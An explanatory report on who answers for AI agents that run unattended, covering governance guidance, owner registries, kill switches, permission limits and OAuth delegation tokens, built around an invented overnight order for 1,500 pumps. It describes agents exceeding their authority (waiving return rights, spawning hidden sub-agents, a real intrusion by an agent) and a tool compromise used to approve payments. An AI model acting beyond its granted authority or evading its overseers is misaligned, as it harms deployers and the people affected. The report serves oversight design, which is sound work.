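# Who answers for AI agents that run in the background with no user present

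## What is an AI agent with no user present, and what does answering for it involve?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using software tools. Many agents work alongside a person, who types a request and reads the result. Others start on a timer, when a database record changes or when another program sends a message, and they may finish before anyone looks. Such an agent can buy goods, send payments or alter records. When it does damage, somebody has to answer for it, and an organisation can prepare for that by naming an employee as the agent's owner. How much this helps depends on what answering for the agent includes and how much of it one person can do.

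### How an agent works

There is no agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead lists some common features. Agents plan, decide and act with a degree of independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. In the framework's description, a model, usually a large language model, interprets inputs and works out what to do next. Instructions in ordinary language set the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier work. Tools let the agent act on other systems, for instance by writing to a database or making a transaction. An agent can also call another agent as a tool and give it part of the task, and the second agent is then a sub-agent.

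Ordinary program code connects these parts. In *Headless Agents*, the software developer Lhotka (2026) calls this code the harness. It passes the instructions and the latest input to the model, runs any tool call the model generates, returns the result, and repeats these steps until the model generates no more tool calls.

An agent's tools and permissions determine what it can access and change. An agent that can only read the stock database may be wrong about the stock, but it cannot change the records or buy anything. How freely an agent decides depends instead on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. IMDA's scale of involvement runs from a person approving every action to a person only observing, perhaps through a later audit.

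### What starts an agent when no person does

Lhotka lists the usual triggers:

- a timer goes off at a set hour
- a database gains a new record, or a figure in it passes a set limit
- another program leaves a message for the agent to process
- someone saves a new file in a folder that the system watches
- an outside system sends notice of an event
- another agent hands over a task

A background agent is an AI agent that starts in one of these ways and acts with no person present. It can be built exactly like a chat assistant and differ only in what triggers it and where its result goes, but that is enough to remove a safeguard. According to the Inter-American Development Bank's *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026), the most visible uses of AI in government so far are based on the premise that a human starts the action, makes the decisions and is responsible for the outcome. Someone who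 gets a bad answer from a chat assistant can notice it and ask again. When a background agent goes wrong, the first sign may be a downstream consequence days or weeks later, which possibly nobody will ever connect with the agent. Lhotka offers this as a practitioner's judgement, without measurements, though the mechanism is hard to dispute.

The boundary between agents with and without a user present is a little blurred. A person may set an agent a task and then leave it alone. In *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio speaks of agents that can work on a problem "for hours, days". The person who set the task is absent but still chose it and expects a result. An agent running with no user present can also be subject to human approval, since it can stop and wait for it. In *The 2025 AI Agent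 Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied the public documentation of 30 prominent agents, including Breeze, a HubSpot product that businesses use to build their own agents. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. Requiring approval removes some of the benefit of running an agent overnight if it has to wait until morning for someone to respond.

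Businesses were running unattended software long before AI agents existed. These scheduled programs follow fixed rules, such as "if fewer than 300 remain, order 500 from supplier A", so anyone who can read the code can work out what they will do with a given input. Reading an agent's instructions doesn't settle what it will do, because the model determines how they apply to each case. Lhotka sees the demand for agents in tasks that need a little judgement, enough that fixed rules can't handle them. The UK government's *AI Insights* guidance on user-built agents notes that a change in the underlying system can alter how an agent interprets its instructions, so its behaviour can change even when the instructions stay the same.

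IMDA finds that most business deployments combine fixed rules with some autonomy. For example, a model may select what to buy while a conventional program checks the invoice.

### Where background agents are in use

Companies sell agents that can run with no user present. In six of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, all of them business platforms, an event such as a new email or a database change can start the work, and no human takes part while it runs. This doesn't show how many customers have switched the feature on.

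*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence closer to actual use. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or on trial. Of the surveyed systems whose main users were reported, 92.5% served people and the rest served other software. But a system can serve someone who isn't present. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had systems that could work while the user did something else, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. One prepared insurance approvals for clinicians. The sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks, and they warn against reading their results as fixed estimates of prevalence.

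Agents are also gaining more power to act on the outside world. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, classified 177,436 publicly available agent tools. Tools that take such actions, rather than read or analyse data, grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Payments were a fast-growing area with potentially high stakes. However, Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever called the tool or whether anyone was watching.

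Finance has the most detailed surveys. Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* that 52% of industry respondents were adopting agentic AI, although 29% were only piloting it. Four of the industry's five most common uses of AI in general were back-office functions. CIO Dive, a trade news site, cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. The two surveys use different samples and definitions, and none of these figures separates out agents that run with no user present.

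Official statistics on agents are even scarcer. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, reports in *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026) that about 35% of firms with ten or more employees use AI. Its survey's list of technologies doesn't include agents, and the office is still exploring how to measure "agentic workflows". Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) puts "virtual agents or chat bots" into a single category, so it doesn't separate agents from chatbots. It also found that only 7.9% of wholesale businesses use AI of any kind, so a distributor with several agents would be an early adopter there. The closest to an official count is a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which found that one in 50 AI uses in UK finance involved fully autonomous decisions, as The Stack reported in *UK banks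 deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. The number of background agents running today is unknown, as is the number with a named owner.

### The parties

Even a simple agent has several organisations behind it. The main parties are:

- the model developer, which trains the AI model
- the platform provider, which supplies the software on which customers build and run agents
- the tool provider, which supplies the data feeds and connections through which an agent reads and acts
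- the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work for its own purposes
- the owner, the person whom the deployer has named as answerable for that agent
- outsiders, who feel the effects without having had any say in the agent's use

The model developer, platform provider and tool provider are all providers in the general sense. One company can fill several of these roles, and a deployer that builds its own agents takes on much of the platform provider's work. When different companies fill the roles, each has only part of the knowledge. The platform company cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues describe a business agent as the joint product of the platform and the customer, neither of which fully controls or can see into the other's contribution.

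IMDA's list of parties ends with the end user, whose tasks include reporting faults promptly. A background agent may have no end user when it acts. In that case, nobody reports faults unless the deployer assigns the task to someone else or to an automatic alarm.

### An invented example: the order at 02:10

A distributor of heating equipment runs an agent that watches its stock and buys more when it runs low. At 02:10, a data feed from an outside software firm reports 12 circulation pumps in a warehouse that actually holds 1,200. The stock agent treats the apparent fall as a surge in demand and asks a supplier for 1,500 pumps. The supplier's sales agent offers a discount if the distributor gives up the right to return them, and the stock agent accepts. The distributor's payment agent finds that the invoice matches the order and pays £90,000.

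The stock agent's named owner, an operations manager, is asleep and learns of the purchase at seven from a delivery notice. By then the supplier has told a small installation firm that the firm's own pumps will arrive three weeks late.

A fixed reordering program would have acted on the same wrong figure, but it would have bought a quantity that somebody had set in advance, on terms that somebody had agreed to. Here, no person at the distributor chose 1,500 pumps or gave up the right to return them.

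### Causing, accounting, owing and being to blame

It is natural to ask who was responsible for the order, but the word covers several different relations to it.

Whether something caused an event depends on how the event came about. The faulty feed contributed to the order, as did both agents that negotiated it and the people who gave the stock agent power to buy. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) discusses a real intrusion by an AI agent in which no human directed each step, although human choices about the agent's instructions and containment shaped the whole episode. Human choices also shaped the pump order, though no human directed each step.

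Accountability is the duty to explain conduct to someone entitled to ask, and to face consequences for it. The operations manager may owe an explanation to the distributor's directors, and the distributor may owe one to its auditors. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. A company can be liable even when no employee was careless.

Blameworthiness depends on what a person knew, could have done and failed to do. If the manager had tested the agent properly and had no reason to doubt the feed, the manager could be accountable for the purchase without deserving blame for it. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, even though blame seems appropriate given the harm. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

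### The four parts of answering for an agent

Answering for an agent means being able to explain what it did and to stop it, repairing or paying for the harm, and bearing a sanction. In the distributor's case, different people could be responsible for each of these.

| Part | What it takes | Who might do it for the 02:10 order |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Records of what the agent read and did, and someone able to interpret them | The manager for the agent's purpose and settings; the platform provider for its records; the software firm for the wrong figure |
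| Stop | Knowledge that something is wrong, the power to intervene, and time | Night-time technical staff, if there are any; the platform provider; the manager once awake |
| Repair or pay | Money, or the means to reverse the transaction | The distributor; the supplier, if it agrees to take the pumps back; the software firm, if its contract provides for this |
| Bear a sanction | Something to lose, such as a job, a licence or money | The manager, through discipline at work; the distributor, through a penalty |

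The power to stop an agent and the authority it acts under can easily belong to different parties. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes an agent's mandate, which is its authority to act for someone, from operational control, which belongs to whoever keeps it running and can shut it down. A software vendor may hold that control while its customer holds the mandate. The distributor could then withdraw the stock agent's authority to buy and still need the vendor to end the process. The paper calls the party with operational control the "owner", which will often be a company and may well not be the employee listed beside the agent in a register.

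Practitioners quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) feared agents that keep setting themselves tasks with no clear human owner to shut them down, especially when those agents can make irreversible changes. The paper also reports that regulators want the deployer to be responsible, not the company that sold the model. The practitioners replied that deployers find it hard to maintain human oversight of every agent and every decision.

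*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises two models of accountability described by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh. One ties every agent to a legally responsible human. The other makes the agent itself answerable by giving it legal personhood and assets that a court could use to pay a judgment. Those assets would cover some or all of the £90,000, but someone would still need to explain the order and have the power to stop the next one. An agent has no career or professional standing to protect, as DeBardeleben points out, so the consequences of a sanction would fall on the people and institutions around it. Retraining a model or switching it off may well prevent a repeat, but the prospect gives the model no personal stake when it selects an action.

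That leaves people and organisations, who disagree on how to divide the task. Garvey and colleagues asked about accountability for AI in finance in general. The most common answer among regulators, at 38%, was that the regulated institution should carry primary responsibility. Only 18% of industry respondents and 16% of vendors agreed. Industry respondents and vendors most often preferred to decide case by case. A named owner would then find out which parts of answering for the agent were theirs only after the harm.

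## What must a named human owner do under current rules and guidance?

Few official texts give duties to a named owner. Most address the organisation that deploys the agent and tell it, in varying detail, to make people accountable. Much of this is guidance that a company can ignore without penalty. The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties of human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, and none applies before December 2027.

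### Law and guidance

Singapore's framework is voluntary. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), the digital ministry's launch statement from January 2026, presents it as guidance with recommended measures. IMDA revised the framework in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. Version 1.5 adds the risks of several agents working together. It distinguishes the company that supplies an agent platform from the company that builds an application on it. It recommends that deployers review changes to an agent's model, tools or autonomy before making them. It also recommends tracking how often and how quickly people overrule their agents, because a reviewer who approves everything within seconds may no longer be reading what they approve.

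The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in the same month. It wrote the guidance with cyber security agencies from the other Five Eyes intelligence partners, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for government, critical infrastructure and industry. It is also voluntary, and the agencies say not to treat it as legal advice.

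Canada and Australia have also written rules for their own public servants. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives federal departments practical direction and notes that a separate directive on automated decisions may apply. The Australian Government added a section on agents to its AI technical standard in June 2026. The section's status is somewhat unclear because the introduction describes the content as best-practice guidance, while individual criteria state what agencies "must" do. Neither text binds a private company such as the heating distributor.

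The AI Act is law across the EU. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended it in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late.

| Text | Addressed to | Status | Who answers for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA framework, version 1.5 | Organisations that deploy agents | Voluntary | The deployer and the people who oversee the agent |
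| Australian Signals Directorate guidance | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Voluntary | Whoever the organisation's own policy names |
| Government of Canada guide | Federal departments | Internal guidance | A designated human owner |
| Australian Government addendum | Government agencies | Internal standard with "must" criteria | A person whom the agency assigns |
| AI Act, as the European Union amended it | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider and the deployer, which must assign people to oversight |

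### Who can be named

IMDA advises deployers to give each agent a unique identity and to tie it to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". A deployer could therefore follow the advice without naming anyone. If the stock agent were tied to a supervising agent, somebody would still have to answer for the supervising agent. A department is a stronger candidate because it has a budget and still exists after any one employee resigns, but everyone in it can assume that a colleague is checking the agent.

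IMDA probably does not intend accountability to end with a machine. Elsewhere in the framework, it states that deployers and the humans who oversee agents remain accountable for what the agents do, and it asks deployers to give users a human contact for complaints. The identity rule seems to be mainly about tracking. Still, a company that reads only that rule could list all its agents without naming a human owner for any of them.

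The Canadian guide is much stricter. The designated human owner is "always ultimately" accountable, including for steps the agent takes on its own under permissions the department has approved. The owner is also accountable for any sub-agents the agent uses. It is somewhat unclear whether this still applies when an agent exceeds its permissions, though "always" suggests it does.

Australian agencies must also assign human accountability for their agents' decisions. The addendum suggests extending this to outcomes that several agents produce together and to decisions that agents reach over many steps with no person involved. It also suggests defining who is accountable for data from outside systems. If the distributor followed that suggestion, it would decide in advance who checks the feed that reported 12 pumps, and the software firm would know what it had promised.

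The Five Eyes agencies let each organisation choose the person. They ask it to define legal accountability and risk ownership in its policies, and to assign responsibility for errors clearly before they happen, because this is hard to do afterwards. In their example, a group of agents wrongly approves a payment. One agent planned the task, another retrieved the information and another carried out the payment, each within a narrow scope. The logs are fragmented, and nobody can easily tell which component or design choice caused the mistake. Agents may also start sub-agents that operators cannot see, and the same prompt can produce a different action the next time. Naming an owner would settle whom to ask about such a payment, but that person might not be able to explain it.

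### Dividing the work

One person cannot design an agent, secure it, test it and watch it, so IMDA sketches a division of duties inside the deployer:

- senior leaders set the goals, the permitted uses, the limits on data access and the route for escalating problems
- product teams design, build and test the agent, monitor it in use and teach people how to use it
- cybersecurity teams set minimum safeguards and test the agent against attacks
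- users follow the rules, attend training and report faults

None of these groups is called the owner, but the role appears in a case study that the accounting firm PwC Singapore contributed to version 1.5, about three agents that draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the system serves a legitimate business need. The owner remains accountable for the system's responsible use, including whether suitable human oversight is in place. A technology risk team advises on controls. An internal unit called the AI Factory builds the system, sets its guardrails and watches for changes in the underlying model. Specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it.

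The owner in this arrangement relies on other people for nearly all the information that would reveal a fault. That may be fine for report drafts, because a specialist reads each one. No specialist checks each order from an agent that buys pumps overnight, so the owner would need the technical unit to pass on what it sees. IMDA presents its division of duties only as an illustration and leaves each deployer to work out how information reaches the accountable person.

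Outside suppliers complicate the division further. IMDA tells deployers to cover security, performance and data protection in their contracts, and to ask vendors for controls such as a separate identity for each agent and a log of its tool calls. If a vendor cannot supply these controls, the deployer should look for another product or give the agent less to do. An operations manager rarely negotiates software contracts, so the person who answers for the stock agent may have had no say in what its vendor must disclose.

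The Five Eyes agencies include a stricter requirement among their prerequisites. Organisations should build in only components that the system's owner "fully understands" and whose risks the owner accepts. It is hard to see how an owner could fully understand a large language model when the same agencies describe agents' decision-making as opaque. A realistic requirement would be for the owner to understand what the agent can access, what it can change and how it has failed in tests.

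### Which actions should wait for a person

IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale", so it asks deployers to choose checkpoints where the agent must stop for approval. It suggests checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, actions that may create liability, irreversible steps such as payments or deletions, and unusual behaviour. Users can add their own, for example for purchases above a certain sum.

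The order at 02:10 would have met several of these conditions. Accepting the loss of return rights could create liability, an order for 1,500 pumps was presumably unusual, and the £90,000 was a payment. IMDA also recommends that the system refuse an action by default when its human supervisors are unreachable, so the order would have waited until the operations manager was awake.

The framework also covers the form of an approval request, which should be short and make the risk clear. Long logs are a poor basis for a decision. For a complex plan, letting the person edit it may work better than asking for a yes or no. For high-risk actions, the deployer can require the person to give a written reason before approving or rejecting.

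The framework includes an example from the software company Dayos, which replaced its internal IT ticketing software with an agent. Dayos sorted ticket types by how severe a mistake would be, whether it could be undone and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The split is sensible, but even in the most automated group, the employee who raised the ticket confirms the proposed fix. A background agent has no user present to do this, so a deployer copying the scheme should probably put fewer tasks in that group.

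Canada's guide sets a stricter default. Departments should require human confirmation when an agent's action changes the state of a system, by sending, publishing, approving, spending or updating records. They may leave this out only if the likely impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible. The guide is also unusual in treating oversight as a staffing cost. Departments must plan how much oversight an agent will need and who will pay for it, and allow for reviewers getting tired.

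The Five Eyes agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They add that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Taken literally, the limit to low-risk tasks rules out letting the stock agent commit £90,000. Yet the same document sets out controls for high-risk agents and recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to go beyond low-risk tasks. Stein's finding that payment tools for agents are growing fast suggests they are right.

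One of their examples shows how an agent can drift out of the low-risk group. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments with the agent's permissions. The logs look legitimate because every action took place under a trusted identity. A year after launch, the running system would be quite different from the one an owner had signed off.

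Australian agencies can choose between two models of oversight. A human "in the loop" approves steps before they happen. A human "on the loop" observes the system as it runs and intervenes when needed. The second model suits background agents better, but it still requires an observer. If nobody is watching at night and no alarm will wake anyone, the agency has neither form of oversight. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA advises against leaving the agent unsupervised for extended periods. This advice is sound for immature software, but awkward for any business that wants an agent because it can work unsupervised.

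### The duties in EU law

Two articles of the AI Act deal with the people who oversee a high-risk system. Article 14 is mainly about design. In the amended text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
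- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

These abilities must be appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system effectively while it is in use, including overnight for a background agent. It does not require anyone to watch continuously, and the measures depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context. Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is the only use for which the article requires two competent people to confirm a result before the deployer acts on it, and it allows exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

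The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system and report serious incidents immediately. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. It must keep the automatic logs for at least six months to the extent that it controls them, a condition that matters when the logs are on a vendor's servers.

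The requirement of authority and support comes closer than anything else in these texts to protecting a named person from being given a title without the power to act on it. An employer that assigned oversight to a junior clerk who could not stop the system would be in breach. But the duty belongs to the deployer, which remains free to organise its own staff, and the act's penalties fall on operators such as providers and deployers. Article 26 gives the employee who watches the system no separate right to that authority and does not expose them to a fine. Senior manager rules in UK finance, by contrast, make named individuals personally answerable to the regulator.

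Many background agents fall outside these duties. For infrastructure, the act's list of high-risk uses covers AI safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, adds systems that adjust traffic lights, detect heavy loads on vulnerable bridges or sense water pressure. Components used only for cybersecurity don't count, according to a recital of the act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

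The 2026 amendments narrowed what counts as a safety component. A system used solely for automation, convenience, service efficiency or performance optimisation, in ways unrelated to safety, no longer qualifies unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Suppose a water company runs an agent overnight to schedule its pumps and save electricity. The agent's purpose is optimisation, which suggests it is not high-risk, but the exception may apply if a bad schedule could leave a hospital without water. The company would have to work out what a failure could do before it knew whether Articles 14 and 26 applied.

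The distributor sells heating equipment but does not supply heating, and its agent, which reorders stock, isn't a safety component. On these facts, the AI Act would not require the distributor to assign anyone to oversee the agent.

The duties for the infrastructure uses and the other high-risk uses on the same list apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, they apply from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market or in service by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a deployer could run an older high-risk agent for years without these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

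### Keeping the owner's name up to date

A deployer needs a record of which agents it runs before it can say who owns them. The Five Eyes agencies recommend a trusted registry that links each agent's identity to its authorised role. They say the organisation should regularly compare the registry with the agents running, and its systems should refuse access to any agent that isn't listed. IMDA similarly wants a central system to issue identities and record permissions. It is concerned about "agent sprawl", where agents multiply across an organisation without central management.

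A registry of this kind can be complete and still not name a person. The Five Eyes agencies want it to record the agent's role, not a person's, and IMDA would accept a department. Commercial identity products can record who is responsible. IMDA cites Microsoft's Entra Agent ID as an example of an identity system extended to agents. When Microsoft previewed the product in late 2025, its documentation distinguished an owner, who administers the agent technically, from a sponsor, who is accountable for its business purpose and for decisions about its future. Microsoft's sponsor is closer to what the Canadian guide means by an owner. At the distributor, an IT administrator might be the stock agent's owner in Microsoft's sense, and the operations manager its sponsor. A company that splits the role this way has to decide which of the two will stop the agent at night.

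Names in a registry also go out of date. An agent with its own account and credentials can keep running after its owner resigns or changes jobs. An agent left without an owner in this way, or one that never had an owner, is an orphaned agent. It may work well for months, but when it fails, alerts may go to a closed mailbox and nobody may remember why it has permission to spend money. None of the bodies discussed here estimates how many orphaned agents exist.

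Canada has the most complete procedure for preventing this. Each agent needs a named accountable role, a documented route for escalating problems, and a delegate for absences and transitions. Departments must update the record when people change roles. When an owner leaves, the department should pause, reassign or deactivate the agent as part of the departure process, unless someone has explicitly transferred ownership to another designated person. There must be a way to pause an agent whose owner is unclear. The rule covers employees' personal agents as well as those that run public programmes.

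The Canadian default is to stop an agent that has no owner, which seems right for agents that spend money or change important records. Pausing the stock agent could leave the distributor short of pumps, although a fixed reordering program could cover the gap. The harm from letting an agent run without an owner is harder to see and can be much greater.

The other guidance would miss some orphaned agents. Comparing a registry with the agents in operation will find agents that nobody registered. To find agents whose registered owners have left, the organisation would also have to check the registry against its staff list. IMDA's list of events that should trigger a review of an agent includes a new model, altered tools, a change in business context and odd behaviour, but not the owner's departure. The Australian Government warns that agencies which fail to decommission agents promptly risk lingering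 access and unintended activity, but that warning concerns agents an agency no longer wants, not useful agents that have lost their owners.

An organization can also transfer an agent to a new owner too quickly. The Canadian guide calls for owners to be trained. It also calls for a new risk assessment when an agent's tools, data, permissions or scope change, but not when only the owner changes. A new owner may therefore inherit permissions that made sense only to the person who set them, and would be wise to review them before accepting the role.

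### The powers an owner needs

To have any influence over an agent, its named owner should at least have the power to approve its purpose, limit its permissions, see its records, stop it and retire it. The official texts mention all of these powers, but they mostly assign them to an organisation or a team.

| Power | What the texts provide | Does it belong to the owner personally? |
|---|---|---|
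| Approve the purpose | IMDA gives senior leaders the choice of permitted uses; the Government of Canada tells departments to define the purpose | Only in the PwC example, where the use case owner confirms the business need |
| Limit permissions | All the guidance recommends the minimum access that the task needs | Generally no; technical teams apply the limits |
| See the records | Government of Canada wants logs that auditors can understand and agents cannot alter; the European Commission text makes deployers keep logs | Partly; Article 14 requires that overseers can monitor the system |
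| Stop the agent | Government of Canada and Australian Government call for a kill switch | In EU law, overseers of high-risk systems must be able to interrupt them |
| Retire the agent | Government of Canada and Australian Government cover decommissioning | No text gives the owner the final decision |

Canada's guide states the owner's accountability most clearly and lists good controls, but it does not require the owner to hold those controls. A department could follow the guide and still name an owner who has to ask the IT service to pause the agent. The AI Act requires that people assigned to oversee high-risk systems be able to, among other things, stop the system, but this requirement does not apply yet.

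For an agent that runs at night, the power to limit its permissions is probably more useful than the power to stop it, because limits work even if nobody notices a problem in time. The data privacy company Terminal 3 describes using such limits in IMDA's framework. Before each monthly payroll run, the human resources director gives the payroll agent a digital credential that sets which employee records it may use, which expenses it may accept and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware checks each action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. This is the company's own account, but limits like these don't require its product. If the operations manager had capped the stock agent at 300 pumps a night and barred it from changing return terms, the 02:10 order could not have gone through.

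Limits of this kind are useful only if the agent can't get around them. IMDA prefers controls built into the surrounding system to instructions in a prompt, because an agent may misread or ignore an instruction. It also advises that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves, which prevents an employee from using an agent to reach forbidden data. The owner may therefore need a more senior colleague to authorise some of the agent's work, and that colleague then shares in the decision. IMDA asks deployers to record such delegations clearly.

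Stopping an agent safely also takes preparation. The Canadian guide calls for a kill switch outside the agent and a recovery plan prepared in advance. In one of its illustrative case studies, a customer service agent that should only draft replies starts triggering ticket closures during a surge in demand. The system automatically pauses the agent and alerts the team, and staff reopen the affected tickets using a procedure they have already tested. Reopening a ticket is far easier than recovering £90,000 from a supplier. For payments and contracts, the recovery plan may consist mostly of knowing whom to call and what the contract allows.

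When Canadian departments retire an agent, they should remove its access, archive the records they are required to keep and write down what they learned. The distributor's auditors might ask about the pump order long after the company has replaced the stock agent, and the operations manager would then have little to rely on except those records.

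## Can an agent's action be traced back to a person?

If the auditors ask who ordered 1,500 pumps, the distributor's staff will start with the logs. Each log records whatever identity came with the request, which for a background agent is often an account that belongs to no person. Whether they can trace that account to a person depends on how the distributor set up the agent's credentials, perhaps a year before the order.

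### How a system decides who is calling

A supplier's ordering system usually goes through three steps before it accepts a request:

1. Identification: the caller gives a name, such as "stock-agent".
2. Authentication: the caller proves that the name is its own, for instance with a secret key.
3. Authorisation: the system works out what this caller may do, such as place orders but not change prices.

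Many systems handle authorisation with OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving one program limited access to another without handing over a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a person who wants an online printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. The printing service asks for permission, usually through an authorisation server that the photo site trusts. The person signs in to that server and approves. The printing service receives a grant representing her approval and presents it to the authorisation server with proof of its own identity. The server checks both and issues an access token, which the printing service sends with its request. The photo site checks the token before releasing the photos.

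An access token represents a particular set of permissions for a limited time. Bertocci's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* requires the token to contain the issuer, the intended recipient, the times of issue and expiry, a serial number, the program that requested it and a "subject", which is normally the person who gave permission. The issuer signs the token, and the receiving system rejects it if the signature, issuer or recipient is wrong or if the token has expired. These checks establish that the token is genuine and still valid, but not that any person knows about the request.

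### Three kinds of credentials

The quickest way to get an agent working is to give it a person's password, or a key that several programs share. Hardt listed the problems with this in 2012. The program gets much more access than it needs, and the person can't cut it off without changing the password, which cuts off every other program that uses it. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that lending credentials to agents has still quickly become common.

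If the operations manager had lent the stock agent a personal login, the supplier's log would clearly but wrongly show that the manager ordered 1,500 pumps at 02:10. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, calls the result "a black hole for accountability and forensics". A manager who really did place a reckless order could also blame the agent. Shared keys are worse because anyone who has one can use it, and NIST notes that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

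An agent can instead have an identity of its own. Under OAuth's client credentials grant, a program gets a token by proving its own identity. Hardt says this suits a program that acts on its own behalf or uses access that somebody arranged in advance. No person approves anything at the time, and Bertocci recommends putting the program's identifier in the token's subject field. The Internet Engineering Task Force's draft standard *oauth-client-instance-assertion* (2026) applies the same rule to individual running copies of a program. The running copy becomes the subject, and the token has no separate field for an actor.

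This record is accurate, and it makes sense for a background agent because nobody signs in at 02:10. But it doesn't name a person. An investigator has to look the agent up in the company's registry, which must show who owned it that night, not only who owns it now. South mentions a draft extension to SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across many systems, that would list an agent's owners as part of its account.

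The third arrangement identifies the person and the agent in the same token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones et al., 2020) describes how a program can send the authorisation server one token for the person and another for the agent, and receive a new token with the person as the subject and the agent as the "actor". Jones et al. call this delegation, as distinct from impersonation, in which one party receives another's rights and the receiving system cannot tell the two apart.

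| Arrangement | What the receiving system logs | What an investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Shared or borrowed credentials | The person who lent the password, or a key with no name | Little, since the person, the agent or a thief may have acted |
| Agent's own identity | The agent | Which agent acted; its owner only if the registry is accurate |
| Agent acting for a signed-in user | The user and the agent | Whose authority the agent used |

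### The 02:10 order, token by token

Suppose the distributor used the client credentials grant throughout. In simplified form, the tokens for that night would contain the following:

| Step | Recipient | Subject | Actor | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock agent reads the stock level | Software firm's data feed | stock-agent | none | Read stock |
| Stock agent places the order | Supplier's ordering system | stock-agent | none | Place orders |
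| Payment agent pays the invoice | Bank | payment-agent | none | Make payments |

None of the tokens identifies the operations manager. The last one also omits the stock agent, so anyone working back from the bank's records would have to match invoice numbers to find out which agent placed the order. The tokens also contain nothing about return rights. The stock agent gave those up in messages with the supplier's sales agent, and only the messages would show it.

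With token exchange, the manager could stay in the record all the way to the bank. The payment agent's token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub":   "operations-manager",
  "aud":   "bank-payments",
  "scope": "pay-one-invoice-up-to-18000-pounds",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "stock-agent" }
  }
}
```

Here "sub" is the subject, "aud" the recipient and "scope" the permission. The outer "act" entry identifies the agent now acting, and the one nested inside it identifies the agent that acted before it. A longer chain would have more layers, with the earliest actor in the innermost one.

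The manager was asleep when the authorisation server issued this token, so the authority behind it must come from an earlier approval. OAuth allows this through refresh tokens, which a program can exchange for new access tokens with the same permissions or fewer. The bank's record would then contain the name of someone who approved a type of purchase months ago and knew nothing about this one. For work that lasts days or weeks, South recommends giving the agent a durable identity separate from that of the user who started it. A distributor that follows this advice needs some other record of whose authority the agent is using.

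### Narrowing the permissions

Each agent in a chain should receive less authority than the one before it. South calls this scope attenuation. At £60 a pump, 300 pumps cost £18,000, so the distributor could narrow the permissions like this:

| Holder | Permission |
|---|---|
| Operations manager | Buy any stock within the department's budget |
| Stock agent | Order up to 300 pumps a night, on standard return terms |
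| Payment agent | Pay the one invoice that matches the order, up to £18,000 |

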